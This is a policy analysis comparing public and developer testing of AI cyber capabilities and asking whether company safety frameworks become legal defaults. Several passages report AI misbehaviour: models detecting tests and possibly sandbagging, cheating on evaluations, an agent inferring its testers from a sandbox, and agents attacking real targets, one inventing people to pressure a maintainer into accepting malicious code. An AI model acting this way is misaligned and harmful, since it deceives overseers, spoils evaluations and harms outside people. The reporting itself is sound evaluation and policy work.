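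UK AISI had also tested GLM-5.2. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI used different tasks and also found Opus 4.6 to be the closest match. The agreement is reassuring, but the two results aren't fully independent, because CAISI runs its tests with Inspect, the testing software that AISI wrote. GLM-5.2 did worse on the cyber ranges, where it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

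### How precise the public scores are

The standard errors that CAISI published for ExploitBench are very small for a test with 41 flaws. They match, to the decimal place, the errors for 1,968 independent results, the number produced by three runs at 41 flaws with 16 flags each. But the flags for a single flaw aren't independent. A model that can't even crash V8 through a flaw is unlikely to take control of it, so one early failure can mean missing a dozen flags. In the extreme case, where a model always earned either all 16 flags or none, the standard error on Mythos Preview's score would be 7.7 points instead of 1.1. The correct figure is somewhere between the two.

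GLM-5.2's scores suggest the same problem. On the same benchmark, it scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Either the set-up changed or scores vary more than the published error estimates imply. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably real anyway, especially as the same flaws affected both models, but GPT-5.5's 2.6-point lead over Opus 4.8 may not be.

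Uncertainty about a model's success rate matters most near a threshold, and reducing it would be cheap. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 at Opus 4.6's advertised prices, so a hundred attempts would cost around $8,500. If a model succeeded in 30 of them, the range of plausible success rates would shrink from 7–65% to about 21–40%. According to its publications list, AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. A standard could require similar testing for any model that scored close to the threshold.

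### Developers' figures beside public ones

Anthropic, UK AISI and CAISI all gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag tasks, and the results look very different.

| Tester | Tasks | Attempts and budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 from Cybench | Ten attempts each | 100% |
| UK AISI | Its own expert-level tasks | Five attempts each, up to 50 million tokens | 73% |
| CAISI | 285 from CTF-Archive | A million weighted tokens | 65.6% |

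Cybench is an older public benchmark that Anthropic itself dismissed as too easy, and the two public bodies chose harder tasks. AISI also allowed a much larger budget than CAISI. Any of these differences could explain the spread in scores, so it should not be read as a sign that a developer scored itself generously. Separating their effects would require running the same tasks under the same rules.

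OpenAI's models allow a slightly better comparison, because several testers have compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run and Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

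| Tester | Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploiting software like its own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular, a private laboratory | Long attacks, average success | 59% | 27% |
| UK AISI | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | None |

All three testers found that Astra was much stronger than Sol. AISI, the public body, had the most dramatic result, so it doesn't seem to have been worse than OpenAI at getting the most out of OpenAI's model. This is decent evidence that AISI is skilled at elicitation, although OpenAI cooperated with it and the tests measured different things.

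ExploitBench comes closest to a shared test, since both OpenAI and CAISI have used it. But OpenAI credits a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds in full, while CAISI counts flags. The leading models in July ran their own code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Under OpenAI's rule, the same performance could earn credit for anywhere from 20 to about 40 flaws, depending on whether the models succeeded on the same flaws each time. OpenAI's 100% for Astra therefore can't be compared with CAISI's 57% for Mythos Preview.

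For a fair comparison, both parties would have to test the same version of a model on the same flaws, with the same budget and supporting software, and with the same safeguards switched off. OpenAI could publish Astra's results for each flaw and each attempt, and CAISSI could run Astra under its 300-message limit. If CAISSI scored much lower, the difference would measure how much worse it was at eliciting the model's capabilities. Both already have the benchmark, so the comparison would mostly need OpenAI's permission.

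CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Low scores do little harm when the aim is to rank models tested under the same conditions, which is most of what public bodies have done so far. They matter more when a threshold is applied, because whether a model crosses it depends on its absolute score.

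A public body's lower score doesn't prove that the developer's claim is right, either. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored about 86% as high as Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but only 69% as high on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Some of that drop may come from PortBench's task, translating programs between languages, but a drop would also be expected if the public test had leaked into training data.

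Two competent outside evaluators can disagree about the same model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security firm XBOW thought Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. CAISI found it the best of four models at building exploits. XBOW mainly attacks live websites, where a model has to interact with a running system, while ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw in a browser engine. If a standard covered only whether a model could "exploit vulnerabilities", XBOW and CAISI would give different answers.

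### Why cyber tests go out of date

The Last Ones was a useful test of the strongest models for a few months. Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it in April, and by late July four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had solved it. AISI had warned in its first report that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the best models, and it built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body.

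Zero Energy may stop being useful even sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports its speed. OpenAI released Sol in July and Astra in September, so the range went from unsolved to solved every time between two consecutive models. The range can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, and it has little use as an early warning because no tested model scored in the middle. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models, which might fill that gap.

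AISI has also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast cyber ability grows. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task models can complete would double before NIST finished considering the comments on a typical draft.

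A test also becomes less useful once its answers appear in training data. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, which were recent enough to avoid this when they were chosen, but OpenAI found Astra recalling a 2024 exploit from its training data. Every public benchmark built from real flaws will have this problem as newer models train on newer text.

A test can also become outdated because its scores depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. In separate work, AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model looks and how fast the field appears to be advancing. A threshold set under one budget therefore becomes too lenient once attackers can use a larger one.

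Equal token limits can also be unfair, because tokens don't cost the same for every model. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The price of one attempt with Opus 4.6 would buy 71 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts would help little if V4-Pro got lost at the same step every time, but Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models no longer get lost as they did six months earlier and can now overtake a frontier model given more time. A criminal has a budget in dollars, so a standard should require scores per dollar as well as per token.

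The last problem is that models can detect that they are being tested. In April, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Apollo Research (2026) notes that recent models have said outright that they thought they were being tested, and warns that this could make safety evaluations unreliable. The main concern for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

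Cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, usually raises a model's score, while holding back lowers it. Testers can't count on the two errors cancelling out, because a model could cheat on one task and hold back on another. They can catch much of the cheating by reading transcripts, but when a model holds back without saying so, the transcript looks like an ordinary failure.

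### Accidents during testing

This summer, several AI models attacked the wrong targets during cyber tests, and one of the more serious accidents happened at UK AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts on two cyber ranges. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 attempts therefore included such actions, compared with one in 35 for Sol.

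In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI investigated and found no resulting harm. AISI admits that in several incidents the outcome depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as an attacker would, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters, and it hadn't told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt was a measurement error as well as a safety one, because the results of a model that has been misinformed about a task don't show what it can do.

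The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and shut everything down within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran. AISI published its account a week later and said it would ask METR for an outside review.

Developers and their contractors did no better. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Irregular, which tests models for several leading companies, told models that they had no internet access when a configuration mistake had given it to them. In one exercise, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world. Johnson mentions further incidents at Anthropic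 and Meta. Because so many organisations made similar mistakes, the accidents are a poor reason to prefer either public or private testers.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they agree on scope, internet access and when to stop.

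The new controls make tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. A model that can't download a tool it would otherwise use may score lower than it would have in June, so results from before and after the change might not be comparable. A standard should therefore specify the network access allowed in a test as precisely as it specifies the number of attempts.

AISI and Anthropic have since investigated why Mythos 5 behaved this way. They agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement over why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory.

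### What public testers still need from developers

Public bodies published their results for the Chinese models much faster than AISI published its Zero Energy results for Astra. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, came out 22 days after the model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only seven days, even though Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. The Zero Energy results came out 89 days after Astra's release. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was already testing Astra on 7 August, when it announced that the model might meet its Critical threshold. The public got that warning 116 days before AISI's result. AISI's pause probably explains part of the delay, and AISI may have told OpenAI or the British government what it found much earlier.

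To measure a model's full ability, public testers need the developer to switch off the filters. In the July assessments, the American models' capability scores came from versions that ordinary customers can't use. AISI said in September 2025 that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI had benefited from "in-depth model access", including private tools and details of the safeguards. Developers can withdraw any of this access.

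Governments can also interfere with public testing. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, according to Politico, the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to AISI. A senior American official said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI has published the most detailed public tests of American models' cyber abilities, so the policy delays the best public source of evidence. CAISSI has not published comparable tests of the same models.

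AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers and hopes instead to contribute to technical standards. That role suits AISI, which has shown that it can build demanding cyber ranges, compare models under equal conditions and admit what its results leave out. CAISI has shown that it can assess an open-weight model from start to finish without the developer's help. Developers are still ahead in testing unfinished models and attacking fully patched commercial products, and they alone decide what outsiders can test before release.

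If a developer refused to cooperate, AISI or CAISI could still buy customer access to the released model. But that version would have its filters on, so their tests would mostly measure the filters rather than the model's underlying cyber capability.

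## Do early company standards become the default?

Laws, contracts and audits may already depend on the companies' own standards by the time public testers have the access they need. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any government had set a cyber threshold. Critics worry that these frameworks will be hard to replace simply because they came first.

So far, early company standards have only partly become the default. No public rule adopts one company's definition of a dangerous cyber capability, and the companies' tests rarely last a year. But California and New York have written into law the practice of each developer setting its own thresholds, which could easily outlast all the thresholds now in use.

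### How a company's standard spreads

Legislation is the most direct way for early company standards to become the default. Legislators who want safety rules but have few technical staff can require companies to follow the policies those companies have already published. Those policies then have legal force, although nobody in government has approved their contents.

Auditors help make early company standards the default because they need criteria to audit against. Under the American accounting profession's rules for this kind of work, those criteria must be measurable and available to the people who read the report. For a cyber threshold, the developer's framework is often the only source of criteria. An auditor could use OpenAI's framework to check whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT-6 Astra before launch, but the framework's vague wording would make the rating hard to check.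 Audits would then mostly confirm that a company had followed its procedure, and nobody would examine the threshold.

Auditors also save time when clients share a standard. Suppose an audit firm needs 200 hours to learn a set of criteria and 300 hours to apply it to one developer. Auditing six developers under six frameworks would take 3,000 hours, but auditing them all under one would take 2,000. The firm therefore has a good reason to press for shared criteria, and the quickest way to get them is to adopt an existing document.

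Buyers and insurers copy for similar reasons. A bank that wants to use an AI model will rarely design its own cyber tests, so its lawyers will probably reuse a clause from an earlier contract. An insurer will ask for documents that applicants already have. METR (2025) has made copying easier with a free safety framework template, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and secondarily on the companies' existing policies. METR warns that the template isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework, but a small developer in a hurry might treat it as one. For cyber tiers, though, copying by buyers and insurers is still mostly a prediction, and no insurer appears to have tied a premium to whether a model is rated High or Critical.

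A standard also gets harder to change once people compare new results with old ones. If a developer replaces a test it has reported for three years, readers can't tell whether a jump in the score comes from the model or the change of test. This effect is weak for cyber capability because the tests go out of date quickly, and a company loses little by retiring a test on which its models score 100%. The tier definitions have lasted longer than the tests. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag test, but it still rated Astra by its old definitions of High and Critical.

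People also get used to one method. An agency that has built its tests on one piece of software would have to rebuild them and retrain its staff to switch. The software that becomes a default can come from a public body rather than a developer. CAISSI runs tests with Inspect, which UK AISI wrote and which is one of the field's more durable defaults.

### What the state laws leave to developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, and describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The law sets no capability threshold and requires no particular test or number of attempts. California's Department of Technology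 must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

SB 53 also covers less cyber risk than most of the companies' own frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert-level help to a human attacker counts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for hacking. If a criminal used a model to write exploits and then personally directed an attack on hospitals that caused $2 billion in damage, the cyberattack clause wouldn't seem to apply. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a threshold for fully autonomous attacks and none for helping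 novices, even though most developers' thresholds address that danger.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises to restrict any model that breaks into three of five named products within 24 hours, while another promises to restrict any model that gives attackers "significant" help. If both release a model that breaks into three products, the first has plainly broken its promise, but the second can argue that the help wasn't significant. The embarrassment would probably matter more than the money, since the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, but it would still fall on the company that had been more precise.

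A developer can also change the rule it has to follow. If it materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer could apparently start using the new version before publishing it. This is still better than a purely voluntary policy, because the company has to explain the change and can't lawfully mislead the public about whether it complied. The law has already had some effect on cyber, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold but the document Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53 does.

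New York lawmakers replaced much of the state's RAISE Act with text similar to California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. Its clause on thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk are almost word for word the same as California's. Senator Gounardes introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026, only 101 days after California's governor signed SB 53. Brookings describes SB 53 as a template that could shape federal and international rules.

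Both legislatures also found that the major developers had established frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice". The legislatures endorsed the practice of writing and publishing a framework, not the thresholds in any particular one. But SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't define that term, so a developer could satisfy the requirement by citing other companies' practices.

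New York's law is stricter in a few ways. Developers must describe their approach "in detail", and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor signed the final version on 27 March and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably make developers publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the safeguards used in each cyber test. A rule setting the threshold would be harder to defend in court, because the statute leaves that choice to the developer.

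### What the EU code adds

The EU leaves developers less room to set their own standards. Companies can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyber offence. For each risk, the company defines its own tiers, but it must base them on capabilities, make them measurable and justify them. It must also add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

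The code requires at least one tier higher than anything the model has reached. The two cyber tiers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would no longer satisfy this on their own, because Astra has already reached the higher one. Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift" would also be hard to defend as measurable without a number, which the code doesn't supply.

Defining the tiers in advance probably won't stop companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, although CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical for that purpose. The code lets a signatory update its framework, as long as it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. A company under pressure could therefore revise its framework first and release afterwards, though it would have to explain the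 change to a regulator.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had already explained in July how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code.

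| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk covered | Catastrophic attacks by a model without human supervision | The same | Cyber offence in general |
| Who writes the threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Conditions on the threshold | Developer must publish its approach | Developer must publish its approach in detail | Measurable, based on capabilities, justified, with a safety margin |
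| Who can challenge the developer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can add rules | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The code also requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art". A handful of companies do most of this work, so their practice will largely determine what counts as state-of-the-art. But the requirement makes a fixed default less likely, because a developer that kept using an outdated test would not meet it, even if everyone had once accepted that test.

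### Who writes the standards for the Accord's auditors?

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. First, a company needs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber risks. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members oversees everyone involved.

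The Accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies set dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

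| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors therefore start up to a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces from Reuters the White House statement's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". On a plain reading, each company writes its own standards. An auditor hired in December might be tempted to help draft the January standards, but it would then be reviewing its own work.

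The companies could use their regular meetings to write a joint standard, but they are unlikely to finish one by 31 January. NIST's benchmark guidance is still a draft. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, but it covers management procedures, and a company could pass without having any cyber threshold. So the first audits will almost certainly test each company against rules it wrote itself.

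Early company standards may not address dangerous cyber capabilities very directly. The December statement emphasises controls to stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after a summer of accidents during tests. But a company could contain its own agents perfectly and still sell a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. An auditor could check the containment without examining the capability threshold.

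The bigger risk is that if Congress decides in 2028 to turn the Accord into law, the obvious text to start from will be whatever the auditors have been using. By then, six companies will have built procedures around it, and the audit firms will have trained people to apply it.

### The federal preference for consensus standards

Federal law offers some protection against early company standards becoming the default. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses something else must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the office's Circular A-119, the process for developing a consensus standard must be open to interested parties, balance their interests so that none dominates, follow due process,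 give objectors a way to appeal, and aim for general agreement, though not unanimity.

A single company's framework meets almost none of these requirements. OpenAI's leadership adopts the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's board approves its policy after consulting the company's own trust. A competitor, a hospital or an independent researcher can send comments but cannot vote or appeal. The Frontier Model Forum's reports reflect agreement among several companies, but all of its members are developers, so the process isn't balanced. The meetings under the Accord would have the same problem unless the six companies included outsiders. California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" requires none of these procedures, though it may sound like the federal term.

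However, the rule offers limited protection. It doesn't bind states, private auditors, insurers or Congress. If no suitable consensus standard exists, a federal agency may use another private standard, including a company's. International standards commonly take about three years to write, so one begun in January 2027 might be finished in 2030. Until then, agencies would have no consensus standard to prefer.

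The circular also leaves regulators free to decide how much risk is acceptable, but encourages them to use consensus test methods to find out whether a product is within the limit. Cyber capability evaluations could divide the work the same way, with a standards body writing the rules on attempts, budgets and scoring, and a public authority choosing the threshold. Developers could then help write the rules without controlling the threshold.

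### CVSS: a private score in a public database

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A council that advises the US president on infrastructure sponsored the first version, released in 2005, and chose FIRST, a private association of security response teams, to maintain it. NIST used the scores in its National Vulnerability Database, which security teams around the world consult. The payment card industry then adopted the scores too, and a merchant generally fails its external security scan if the scanner finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or higher.

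Improving a measure can change old results, as happened when FIRST published version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in June 2015. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, scored 5.0 under version 2, which counted the leak as a partial loss of confidentiality. It scores 7.5 under version 3, which counts the same leak as a high loss. A company that repaired everything above 7.0 within a month could have left Heartbleed for later under the old score, but not under the new one.

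NIST kept producing version 2 scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for new flaws until July 2022, seven years after version 3 came out. Version 3 was better, the same organization maintained both versions, and nobody was fighting to keep version 2. The switch still took that long because so many tools and policies used the old scores.

The scoring system's quality had little to do with how long it lasted. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute complained in 2018 that nobody had justified its formula, either formally or empirically. In November 2021, CISA partly bypassed the system by ordering federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, whatever their scores. CISA didn't need to persuade FIRST to change the system, because it had the authority to tell agencies which flaws to prioritize.

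CVSS is a fairly encouraging precedent for private standards, but not for standards controlled by a single company. Software makers take part in FIRST, which maintains CVSS, but no single maker can change the scoring formula the week before its own flaw becomes public. An AI developer that maintains its own capability tiers can do almost the same thing.

### PCI DSS: an industry standard in state law

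Visa started its own security programme for merchants in 2001. Other card companies had programmes too, so a shop that took several cards faced several sets of rules. In December 2004, after Visa's programme had been a separate standard for about three and a half years, the card companies agreed on a single one, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Five of them set up a council in 2006 to maintain it.

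The card companies' shared standard is the most encouraging precedent for the idea that AI developers' mismatched tiers will merge. But the card companies could impose their standard by contract, because a merchant that refused might lose the ability to take cards. Nobody has that power over AI developers. Large buyers come closest, and a bank using models from three developers would have good reason to want a single definition of "High".

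State legislatures then used the industry's standard in their own laws. In 2007 Minnesota copied one of its main ideas, barring merchants from keeping certain card data after a sale. In 2009 Nevada required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. A year later, Washington protected a business from some claims by banks if an assessor had recently certified that it complied.

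Nevada's law stays up to date, but the council can change what the law requires without a vote in Nevada. California's SB 53 works similarly, except that each developer writes its own framework. When Anthropic or OpenAI edits its framework, the company also changes the commitments that California can enforce against it.

PCI DSS has remained in use despite failures. Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. The council revised the standard instead of abandoning it, but even revisions take years. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022, the old version remained valid until March 2024, and some new requirements became mandatory only in March 2025. A threshold for AI cyber capabilities revised on that schedule would be obsolete before it took effect.

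### Credit ratings: a default that Congress removed

Credit ratings show how hard it can be to remove a private judgement from public rules. The agencies' ratings had been opinions for investors, but in the 1930s regulators began using them in bank rules. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks keep highly rated bonds on their books at cost but made them write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative.

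Other regulators copied the idea over the following decades, and ratings spread into insurance rules, pension funds' investment policies and private contracts. Then the agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by bad mortgages. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

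In 2010 Congress gave federal agencies a year to review their rules and ordered them to remove requirements to rely on credit ratings. The Comptroller of the Currency's replacement rule took effect in January 2013, and banks now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower can pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing ratings from its rules in June 2023. The order didn't apply to state insurance regulators or private contracts, and the three largest rating agencies still account for well over 90% of outstanding ratings.

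| Default | Took hold | What displaced it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's own security programme | 2001 | Joint standard from the card companies | About 3½ years |
| CVSS version 2 | 2007 | Version 3, from the same custodian | 15 years, including 7 after version 3 came out |
| PCI DSS | 2004 | Nothing so far; its council revises it | 22 years and counting |
| Credit ratings in federal bank rules | 1931 | Banks' own judgement, by order of Congress | About 81 years |

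Visa's programme was replaced quickly because Visa joined the replacement before legislatures had based laws on the original. Credit ratings stayed in federal bank rules until an act of Congress removed them after a financial crisis. These are only a few cases, and people are more likely to remember defaults that lasted than ones that disappeared, so the cases probably make early standards look more durable than they usually are.

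### What would make the companies' standards easier to replace

Several features of AI should make early company standards easier to replace. Only about five leading developers would have to change, compared with thousands of banks or millions of merchants. Cyber tests stop being useful within months, so evaluators have to choose new ones anyway. The labels "Mythos-class" and "High" have no shared definition, so a new standard wouldn't have to displace a single established one. The legal framework is also new, and New York's law hasn't yet taken effect.

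A better standard has to exist before anyone can switch to it. When Congress removed ratings from bank rules without a ready substitute, each bank had to form its own judgement, and the old ratings remained the easiest reference. A state that dropped the developers' thresholds now would have the same problem. The NSA's classified threshold can't serve as a substitute, because auditors can't apply criteria they aren't allowed to see, and buyers can't put them in contracts.

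Each law that refers to the companies' frameworks is one more law to change if another standard replaces them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain a good model for making such changes easier, but it covers only incident reports. Officials in either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, and a developer can then comply with the federal version instead. Neither law has a similar clause for capability thresholds. If the two legislatures added one, a federal test method could replace the developers' versions in both states as soon as it was ready, without either legislature having to rewrite its whole law.
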